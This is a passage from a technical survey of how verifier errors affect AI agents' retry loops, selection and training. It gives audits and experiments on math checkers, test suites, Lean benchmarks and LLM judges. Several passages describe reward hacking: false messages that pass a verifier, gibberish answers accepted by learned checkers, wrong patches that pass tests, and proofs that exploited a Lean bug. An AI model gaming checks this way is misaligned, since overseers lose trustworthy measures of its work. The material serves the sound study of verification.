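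A retry loop improves an agent's accuracy as long as the verifier accepts a larger share of correct attempts than of wrong ones. For example, if an agent is right 90% of the time and its verifier accepts 70% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong ones, the verifier's verdicts are right only 69% of the time. This is well below the agent's own accuracy, but retrying until the verifier accepts an attempt still raises accuracy to 94%.

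### Errors that depend on the candidate

The formulas so far assume that every wrong candidate on a task has the same chance of acceptance. If that were true, repeating the check would be an easy way to raise accuracy, because each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by a/f. With the LLM verifier and p = 10%, requiring three acceptances in a row instead of one would raise accuracy from 22% to 63%.

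If 33.6% of wrong answers instead pass every check and the rest never pass, the measured false acceptance rate f is the same, but repeating the check removes no further wrong answers. If false rejections are still random, repetition does remove more correct answers, and accuracy falls to 16%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that the share of wrong candidates passing t checks is the average of Vᵗ, where V is a wrong candidate's own chance of acceptance. This average can be far larger than fᵗ.

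Real verifiers can come close to this bad case. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges, so different models often make the same mistake. With unlimited attempts, taking a majority vote lowers accuracy if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. The judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

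The analysis of J also does not cover reward hacking. One example is the verifier that accepts any message containing "54.04". If the model at first rarely writes such a message without issuing the refund, the false acceptance rate is close to zero and J is close to 1, so the analysis predicts almost undisturbed learning. But training can make these false messages more common, which lowers J. Gupta and Joshi call such errors exploitable and point out that there is no theory for them yet comparable to the one for random errors.

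### Errors shared by generator and verifier

A single pair of error rates also doesn't show how often the agent and the verifier make the same mistake, such as misreading "my last order". If both misread one request in five, accuracy cannot exceed 80% however often the agent retries, even if the verifier makes no other mistakes. A stricter threshold doesn't help if the verifier gives the resulting wrong answers its highest score.

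Lu and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from their own family than from other families. When the verifier and generator came from different families, verification helped less as their solutions became more alike. A verifier's error rates measured on one model's work may therefore understate its error rates on another's. Adding a second generator may not solve this. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved individual MATH problems, so the second model tends to struggle with the same problems as the first.

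## Audits of verifiers on work of known correctness

An audit runs a verifier on a fixed set of candidates already labeled correct or wrong and compares its verdicts with the labels. The false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates the verifier rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. The formulas for retry loops and training use both rates as inputs.

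Most of the work in an audit is getting labels that are more reliable than the verifier. An auditor can construct candidates whose correctness is certain, have people or a stronger model label real work, or compare that work with a reference answer hidden from the verifier. *Veritas* confirmed faults in the official verifiers of agent benchmarks by running a candidate that exposed each one. Any mistake in the labels looks like a mistake by the verifier. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), a researcher reviewed apparent false alarms by hand, with four possible outcomes, including that the verifier was right and the label was wrong.

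### Rewriting correct answers

Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false rejection, so the test needs no labelling. Xin also made rewrites that changed the value, to test for false acceptances. Four checkers returned 307,420 verdicts in total. The table covers only the rewrites that kept the value. LaTeX is the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas.

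| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Coverage | Accepted, where it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and algebraic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The cascade's failures were all parsing errors, and it never rejected an equivalent answer that it could parse. A developer can detect these errors and send the affected answers to another checker, but cannot tell from Math-Verify's output whether a rejection is mistaken.

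Changes to whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the plain one. The first figure is high partly because these changes made up half of the LaTeX configuration's test inputs. That configuration failed on 37.2% of them and on almost the same share of the rewritten sets (37.5%), of which there were only 634. Still, removing a stray full stop is much easier than improving a formula parser.

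The range from 53.8% to 95.2% also depends on the test inputs. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four were not tested on exactly the same inputs. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the cascade scores slightly higher than the string normaliser, but the large gap between the two Math-Verify configurations remains. The two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites, so a benchmark score means little without the checker's configuration.

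The cascade's false acceptances come from its numeric rule, which allows an error of 0.0001 × |r| for a reference r. This tolerance reaches 1 at r = 10,000, so the rule accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000 but rejects 10,000 when the reference is 9,999. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers below this threshold and accepted all 206 at or above it. Its average false acceptance rate of 16.0% therefore depends entirely on the share of references in the test set that are 10,000 or more. If prices were stored in cents, one-cent errors would start to pass at $100.

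### Rules and models on real answers

Constructed rewrites don't show how often models write answers in those forms. Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 real responses to problems from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o compare each with the reference answer. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

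On answers from the strongest model in the study, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, three rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more but lower recall. The paper's headline figure of 86% is the average recall of the simplest checker, a string matcher from the training library VERL. Qwen's checker averaged 92% and Math-Verify 93%. On a set of general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

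Math-Verify's recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve and whose answers are harder to match. A rule that worked well for one model may therefore reject more correct answers from a stronger one.

They then tested prompted and fine-tuned models on the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, about 17% of which were correct. The table gives averages over the four datasets for these answers and for the full sample.

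| Checker | Type | Remaining answers: precision | Remaining answers: recall | All answers: precision | All answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rule | – | – | 99% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Prompted | 66% | 54% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Prompted | 67% | 54% | 97% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Prompted | 68% | 49% | 98% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 84% | 51% | 99% | 93% |
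| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prompted | 80% | 55% | 99% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Prompted | 79% | 59% | 98% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 98% | 91% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Fine-tuned | 79% | 62% | 99% | 94% |
| xVerify-3B | Fine-tuned | 90% | 78% | 99% | 95% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Fine-tuned | 90% | 86% | 99% | 97% |

The checkers have nearly the same precision on the full sample. They differ more on the remaining answers, where general-verifier accepts far more of the correct ones than any prompted model does. Its precision and recall imply that it accepts roughly 2% of the wrong ones, about the same as the prompted Qwen2.5-7B, so its advantage over that model is almost entirely that it rejects fewer correct answers.

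The benchmark by Yan and colleagues covers more kinds of answer. Its standard set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, and at least two people labelled every response. The hard set contains 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. Of these, 291 are correct, so a verifier that rejected every response would be right 70.9% of the time.

| Checker | Type | Accuracy, standard set | Accuracy, hard set |
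|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | – | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | Rule | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | 73.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-8B | Fine-tuned | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | Fine-tuned | 91.8% | 85.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Fine-tuned | 92.6% | 87.9% |

Math-Verify does worse than GPT-4o on the standard set, where half the responses are correct and a checker that rejects too many answers loses accuracy. It does better than GPT-4o on the hard set, which consists mostly of wrong answers that look right to language models. Math-Verify is also much better with numbers (85.6% on the standard set) than with answers in words (51.6%, barely above chance). The five models used to select the hard set could not average much more than 60% on it, because two or three of them had misjudged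 each response in it, so their low scores do not measure how they would perform on ordinary work.

Li, Li and colleagues built the other *VerifyBench* from 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with full responses from the model QwQ-32B. On the mathematics questions, the fine-tuned xVerify-8B was right 81.6% of the time but accepted only 55.8% of correct answers. The prompted Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92.0% of correct answers but was right only 78.2% of the time, so it must have accepted more wrong answers than xVerify-8B.

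The ranking changed with the checkers' output limit. With 8 tokens, the general models that reason before they answer gave no valid verdicts. With 4,000 tokens, one of them, Qwen3-14B, reached 91.1% accuracy and 93.7% recall over all subjects and was slightly more accurate than any xVerify model. An audit of a model-based checker therefore has to use the same output limit as the system in operation.

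### Test suites and formal statements

Symbolic checkers rarely make mistakes in applying their specification, so audits of them mostly look for faults in the specification. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined HumanEval, OpenAI's benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. They raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. ChatGPT proposed new inputs, and a program varied them, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. They got the expected output for each input by running the benchmark's own reference solution.

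One task asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's code sorted the shared elements but then turned them into a set, a data type in which Python does not guarantee any order. The numbers happened to come out sorted with the original inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1]. Across 26 models, the new tests lowered measured success rates by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts. Two open models that had not ranked above ChatGPT moved ahead of it. The models tested are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the extended tests, as in *CodeChat-Eval* (2026).

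More tests can also introduce false rejections. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reviews 2,821 programs that a basic test suite accepted and an extended one rejected. Only 47.57% were wrong. In other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, expected a different convention, or ran into resource limits. An earlier version of the classification rules put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%. Counting every disagreement between the two suites as a false acceptance would have roughly doubled the basic suite's estimated error rate.

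A proof assistant covers every input, not just the tested ones, but its result still depends on the formal statement it is given. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and obtained 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about risky patterns. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0, so a statement that contains a division or subtraction may not mean what its author intended. The checks flag such an expression unless they can prove that the problem cannot arise.

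The tools produced a machine-checkable certificate of the fault for 398 findings. Half of these (199) are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, which a model could cite instead of proving anything. Another 79 are counterexamples to the statement. The 13 versions overlap heavily, so dividing either total by the 10,318 problems does not give an error rate.

An earlier version of another benchmark, CombiBench, included a faulty statement that was meant to define N as the smallest period of a sequence. It assumed that no number below N is a period, but 0 counts as a period in Lean because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumption can never hold, so any conclusion follows from it.

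A statement that is too weak raises a model's score, while a false statement lowers it because no proof exists. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 unprovable statements. Of two models that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the repaired versions and the other solved two. Repairing statements that had been too weak lowered the success rates of the models they tested. Both kinds of fault can occur in the same benchmark, and their effects on the score partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

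The software around Lean's kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success for proofs that had not passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

### Checking without a reference answer

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well prompted models judge work without a reference answer, as a verifier in an agent loop usually has to. They used 15 models both to solve problems and to judge the solutions. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect using a reference answer that the judges were not given.

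Wrong solutions from stronger models were harder to detect. As a judge of mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution was correct by only 1.2 (1/0.83) for Qwen3-32B, compared with 3.1 (1/0.32) for Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. Mistaken labels might explain a little of the effect, because rule-based checks miss more correct answers from strong models. The labels came from Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, with a language model as a second check for correct answers it had missed. But the difference between 68% and 17% is much too large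 for mistaken labels alone to explain.

False rejections depended mainly on problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi found that judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The judges often checked a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing results, so they rejected correct solutions when their own answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such an error in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

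A larger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of judges' accuracy on correct solutions and their accuracy on wrong ones levelled off at about 65%, however good they were at solving problems.

Asking several judges is a common remedy for the errors of one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items. Each item asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the label is the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors coincide and converted this into a number of independent votes:

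effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The votes of k judges are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one if φ is 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

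The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the correct answer on those items. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

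Some of these items are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the majority of 100 people is not always wrong. But the result was similar on RewardBench, which has fixed labels and asks judges to pick the better of two responses. The nine judges were worth 1.99 votes there. Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. Models from the same developer made only slightly more similar errors than other models, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Lu and colleagues had found a clearer benefit from using a different family, but they measured how readily a model accepts another's wrong answers rather than how often two judges err together.

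### What decides the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier accepts or rejects too much depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its family. A check that compares work with a list of acceptable forms will reject correct work in an unlisted form. A check that looks only at some signs of correctness, such as the output for ten inputs, will accept wrong work that shows them.

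Every family includes some verifiers that tend to accept wrong answers and others that tend to reject correct ones. Among token-matching checks, those with a loose tolerance tend to make the first error and those that require an exact match tend to make the second. Among learned checkers, the LLM verifier measured by Cai and colleagues accepted a third of wrong answers, whereas AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model cited by Gupta and Joshi, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

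Who writes a verifier matters most when the verifier is a test suite. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. When a language model wrote additional tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of its attempts were defective and rejected the reference patch. Both sets of tests ran in the same way, but the errors were false acceptances in the original tests and false rejections in the model's.

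The prompt also affects which errors a model makes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for specific kinds of fault in formal statements, using prompts designed to miss as few as possible. It found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were justified. A developer who knows only that a checker is "an LLM judge" or "a test suite" therefore can't tell whether to guard against missed faults or false alarms, and has to measure both.

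### Errors that fixed candidates leave out

An audit's error rates apply only to the kinds of answers it tested. Huang and colleagues also tested their checkers on deliberately bad answers to 471 problems, including strings of gibberish and answers with misleading openings, such as a claim that the answer is correct. General-verifier, which had done best on real answers, accepted 22.1% of the answers with misleading openings and 18.1% of the gibberish. XVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without reasoning first, accepted 0.2% of the answers with misleading openings and none of the gibberish.

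Ordinary test sets contain almost no gibberish answers, so a checker can score well on them and still be vulnerable to reward hacking. Huang and colleagues found a fine-tuned checker vulnerable in their training runs. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits understate how often gibberish answers arise during training, though they found no study that measured this directly.

A verifier inside an agent loop may also have its earlier verdicts and the agent's repairs in its context. According to *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, this history makes language models more likely to accept a candidate. An audit that presents each candidate without this history would not detect the effect.

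Audits also stop at the verdict. Measuring how often an agent then repairs wrong work or spoils correct work requires running the agent.

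## Experiments with a verifier in the agent's correction loop

In experiments on a correction loop, researchers run the whole system and count how many tasks end with a correct answer. They keep the tasks and the generator the same and change only the verifier or the feedback the generator receives.

A correction loop with fifteen attempts may beat a single attempt even if its feedback is useless, because it has fifteen chances to produce a correct answer. To measure what the feedback adds, researchers need a control in which the model makes the same number of attempts without feedback.

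### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues included this control in their 2024 experiments with GPT-4. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the design separates the effects of the verifier, the feedback and the extra attempts more cleanly than the newer experiments do. It used 100 instances from each of four domains:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24.
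- **Graph colouring:** colour a small network, as in the earlier example, with a given number of colours.
- **Blocksworld:** plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of planning problem with its vocabulary replaced, so that an action called "succumb" might require the "pain object" to be true.

For self-critique, GPT-4 wrote an answer and then checked it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with all its earlier answers and critiques in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions of the loop, a program that was always correct checked the answers. Depending on the version, the program reported only that the answer was wrong, identified the first error, or listed every error. For plain resampling, GPT-4 received the original prompt each time, without history or feedback, until the program accepted an answer or the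 attempts ran out.

The table gives the percentage of instances solved. The last row uses no verifier and takes the most common of 15 answers.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
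| Sound checker, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Resampling, 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Resampling, 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common answer | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

### Why self-critique failed in three domains

Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's error rates as a verifier on proposed solutions.

| Domain | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
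| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. At that rate, it would have accepted about one of the 16 colourings it got right on the first attempt and tried to replace the others. It was slightly more likely to accept a wrong colouring than a correct one, so its approval was weak evidence that a colouring was wrong. With these error rates, the retry formula gives an accuracy of 11%, below the 16% for a single answer.

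The actual result was even worse, at 2%, and GPT-4's critiques may explain part of the difference. GPT-4 cited connections that were not in the network and often missed the real conflict. Because every critique stayed in the prompt, a false one could mislead all later attempts.

In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 as the verifier accepted almost no plans, so the loop usually ran to its limit and returned a later, worse plan. Returning the first plan whenever the verifier accepted none would have avoided most of this loss.

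The loop did better on Blocksworld because GPT-4 accepted most correct plans and rejected most wrong ones. The retry formula gives 75% for these error rates, but the loop achieved 55%. Part of the gap comes from hard instances, which the formula doesn't account for. Even with a sound checker, resampling solved only 68% of instances within 15 attempts.

The Game of 24 shows that low error rates on fixed candidates do not guarantee a useful loop. GPT-4's verdicts were right 87% of the time, its best result in the four domains. The formula gives an accuracy of 29%, but the loop solved only 3%. GPT-4's critiques tended to include wrong suggestions, which the formula does not model. Some of its verdicts also contradicted its own calculations. Of the expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 81.6% correctly but accepted only 79.1%.

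### What detailed feedback added

In three of the four domains, naming the first error changed the success rate by no more than two percentage points compared with saying only that the answer was wrong. With 100 instances, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Resampling, which gave no feedback, did about as well with 15 attempts, or 25 in the Game of 24. Its prompts stayed short because they did not accumulate a history. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a checker that recognises a correct one.

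Blocksworld is an exception to this conclusion. Naming the first error there raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% that resampling reached with 25 attempts. The message identified the first action that could not run and the condition it failed to meet, so GPT-4 could often keep the earlier steps and change the rest. The messages in the other domains were harder to act on. Learning that an expression equals 12 gives little idea of how to reach 24, and changing one point's colour to fix a conflict can create another.

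The extra detail in the verifier's messages did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, although the messages were the same kind as in Blocksworld. Without help, GPT-4 solved 40% of the ordinary Blocksworld instances but only 4% of the disguised Mystery Blocksworld instances. Perhaps a model can use a precise fault message only when it already has some grasp of the task. If so, stronger models should benefit from such messages more often than GPT-4 did.

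Stechly and colleagues recommend the LLM-Modulo framework, in which a language model proposes solutions and external checkers decide whether to accept them. When no single program can check the whole task, several critics each check part of it, and a candidate must satisfy them all. For the refund, one critic could look up the delivery record, another recompute the amount, and a third look for the customer's confirmation. The model's own opinion of its work doesn't affect the verdict. A candidate can still pass if it breaks a requirement that none of the critics covers.

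### Newer models in a resampling loop

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so its failures as a critic may not carry over. Lu and colleagues tested newer models in a simpler loop. One model wrote up to ten solutions, stopping when a second model, the verifier, accepted one. If the verifier accepted none, the last attempt counted as the answer. The verifier gave no feedback, so the experiment measured only its verdicts.

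They ran this loop for all 144 pairings of 12 models. The improvement in accuracy closely followed the verifier gain they had calculated from a single round of verdicts, and the match was better with ten attempts than with three. This supports their use of the calculation alone for a larger set of models with up to 72 billion parameters. However, the 12 models were the three smallest from each of four families, so the test does not directly show how the strongest models behave.

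Gains were largest when a model from another family checked the work and smallest when the model checked its own. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checking. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases don't prove that a useful check took place, but the explanation is plausible because a second check has less to find if the first caught the easy mistakes.

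A self-checking loop can therefore bring no gain because the model judges its own answers poorly, as GPT-4 did with its colourings, or because the model judges them fairly well but has already done so before giving its first answer, as may be the case with modern reasoning models. Training to reason at length made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but more useful as verifiers for other model families.

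### Ranking attempts by expected score

A verifier that chooses among finished attempts has to rank them, and a judge that gives each one a mark from 1 to 5 produces many ties. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, avoid ties by using more of the information that the model computes. Before a language model writes a mark, it assigns a probability to every possible mark. Their method calculates the average mark under these probabilities:

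R = Σ p(v) × φ(v), summed over all possible marks v

Here p(v) is the probability the model assigns to the token for mark v, and φ(v) is the mark's numerical value. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge would most likely give both a 5, but their expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9.

The full method uses 20 marks instead of five. It repeats each judgment several times and averages over three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of errors. It then compares attempts in pairs to pick a winner. It requires no training, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

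One example involved two attempts to speed up a database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed one, the agent stopped waiting and ran the original query on a copy of the database that it had altered. Over 100 comparisons, an ordinary five-point judge tied the attempts 88 times and scored the successful one higher 12 times. The expected score on a 20-point scale was higher for the successful attempt 77 times and for the failed one 23 times. Breaking the judge's ties at random would have made it right about 56 times, so the fair estimate of the improvement is 21 cases in 100 rather than 65.

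On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model from another company, chose one. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved 38% of the possible gain. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the improvement amounts to about three more tasks solved.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, Kwok and colleagues took one attempt per task from each of three models and selected one of the three. The selected attempts succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the three models on average and 84.4% for a perfect selector. The best single model scored 76.8%, so selection gained 1.4 points, or seven tasks, over using that model alone.

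The gains were much larger when the agent failed more often and the pool of attempts was bigger. In a different agent setup with 20 attempts per task, comparing every pair of attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench from 52.6% to 67.4%.

The method can also choose individual actions during a run. On TauBench, increasing the number of proposed actions at each step from one to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7%. This suits agents whose actions have real effects, since the agent carries out only one of the nine proposed actions.

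### Checking attempts against the source files

Kwok and colleagues' verifier only reads the attempts, so it cannot look anything up. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave the verifier access to the files and tools that the generator had used. The same model was both generator and verifier, and it had no reference answers. It made ten attempts at each task in five benchmarks of long office and programming jobs that produce reports, spreadsheets or code changes.

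Agreement between attempts did not reliably show that a value was correct. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values shared by all ten attempts were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. A majority vote would therefore often discard a correct value.

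VeriHarness therefore divides the checking between two separate model contexts. In the first, the model looks for evidence that settles disagreements between attempts, and in the second it tries to refute what all the attempts agree on. Suppose a task asks for a company's revenue. Two attempts take $100 million from a draft report, and a third takes $120 million from the final version. In the first context, the model finds from the version history that the final report replaced the draft, which settles the amount. In the second, it finds that the report gives its figures in euros, so all three attempts used the wrong currency. In a third context, the model weighs these findings, picks the best attempt and lists the changes to make.

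The table gives the average score over the five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Expected-score method | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Same model with file access, choice only | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choice only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Same model with file access, choice and revision | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, choice and revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
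| Perfect choice, no revision | 62.7 | 63.1 |

File access alone accounted for about half of VeriHarness's gain from choosing. The rest came from the division of work and from a library of human-written checks. One check requires the model to confirm that a growth rate covers the years in its label. The comparison therefore does not purely test whether a model can find its own mistakes, because the model also had human guidance on where to look.

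The model wrote its own library of checks from scratch, using feedback from the benchmarks' graders on a set of practice tasks. This library raised scores on new tasks by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 on a spreadsheet benchmark, more than the human-written library did. A deployed agent could use such a library without a grader, but building one still requires graded practice tasks.

Most of the gain from choosing among attempts came from tasks on which the attempts disagreed. On the 262 such APEX-Agents tasks, the attempts Opus chose scored 6.1 points above the average attempt, compared with 0.6 points on the 154 tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer. When every attempt contains the same error, choosing among them cannot correct it, but revision can if the verifier notices the error. In about 70% of the shared errors that the verifier missed, it had checked an intermediate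 result, found it correct, and overlooked a mistake in a later step.

Zhang and colleagues compared the verifier's findings on APEX-Agents with the grading and found no case where the verifier had refuted a claim that every attempt got right. In contrast, GPT-4 rejected nearly all correct colourings. The newer model is probably not the only reason for this difference, since VeriHarness also requires evidence from the files for each change.

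### Specific and generic fault messages

VeriHarness changes many things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of a precise fault message. *CLAIMSCOPE* (Akhtar, 2026) tests that effect more directly with Qwen3-8B, a small model. The model judged 72 mathematical claims, 39 of them false, and had to supply a counterexample for each claim it called false. It then revised its answer once. In one condition, a program tested the counterexample and reported the result, including the reason for any failure. In the other, a fixed message warned that the counterexample might be wrong.

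The agent ended with a valid counterexample for 23 of the 39 false claims after the specific message, compared with 15 after the generic warning. The number of fully acceptable answers, which also had to identify the claim's scope and the right correction, rose from 20 to 25 out of 72. After allowing for claims that shared a formula, the 95% confidence interval for this increase was zero to about 20 percentage points.

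All seven tasks that improved with the checker's feedback had the same fault in the first draft. Their claims concerned a sequence that takes one input at each step, and the number of steps in the model's counterexample did not match the length of its input list. The checker reported the mismatch and the model fixed it. Akhtar then wrote a simple rule that set the number of steps to the length of the list. The rule produced the same 25 acceptable answers from the first drafts without a second call to the model.

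The message did not improve the model's judgment of whether claims were true. The model gave 46 correct verdicts after the message and 47 after the generic warning. In its first drafts, it had called 26 of the 33 true claims false. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a small model can act on a message about a formatting fault, but no evidence that such messages improve its mathematics.

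Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, found a similarly small effect in experiments on workflow plans. Each plan had to include every required task, in a permitted order and with a permitted tool. Qwen3-14B had one chance to repair each faulty plan. It repaired 31 of 144 plans when told which rules were broken and 35 when told only that the plan was invalid.

With up to 32 attempts per plan, the detailed message led to a valid repair in 16 of 32 cases and the generic message in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Updating the message after each failure did not raise the total of 16 valid repairs, but it reduced the number of attempts from 591 to 539.

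### Training on the attempts that pass

Salas obtained a much larger effect by training the model on plans that the verifier had accepted. The tasks were Blocksworld problems in which the state of the blocks changes partway through the plan, and VAL checked the results. When Qwen3-14B reasoned at length, it found a valid plan for 24 of 32 practice problems within eight attempts. Salas then trained the same model on those 24 plans to answer without lengthy reasoning.

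In this direct mode, the model solved 1 of 80 new problems before training and 57 after. The untrained model solved 30 when it reasoned at length. Salas repeated the training eight times with different random seeds, and the trained models solved between 45 and 70 problems. The result is robust for this set of plans and this narrow kind of problem.

The contribution of the verifier's accuracy is less clear. Salas compared three ways of picking 24 training plans from the same pool. All 24 plans picked by VAL were valid, compared with 20 of those picked by the model itself and 15 of those picked by a rule that checked only format. In the first comparison, models trained on these sets solved 102, 69 and 55 of 160 new problems, respectively, which looks like strong evidence for the verifier.

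Eight repetitions did not confirm this. VAL's plans gave clearly better results than the model's own choices in two repetitions and clearly worse results in one, and there was no clear difference in the other five. Training each model only once would have suggested that the verifier gave a reliable advantage.

### Choosing an attempt and repairing one

In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 had to recognise a correct answer, stop in time, and write a better answer after each rejection. Choosing among finished attempts is easier because it only requires ranking them correctly. The newer results on choosing among attempts therefore do not refute the older finding about self-critique, and no experiment here repeats the original test with a current model.

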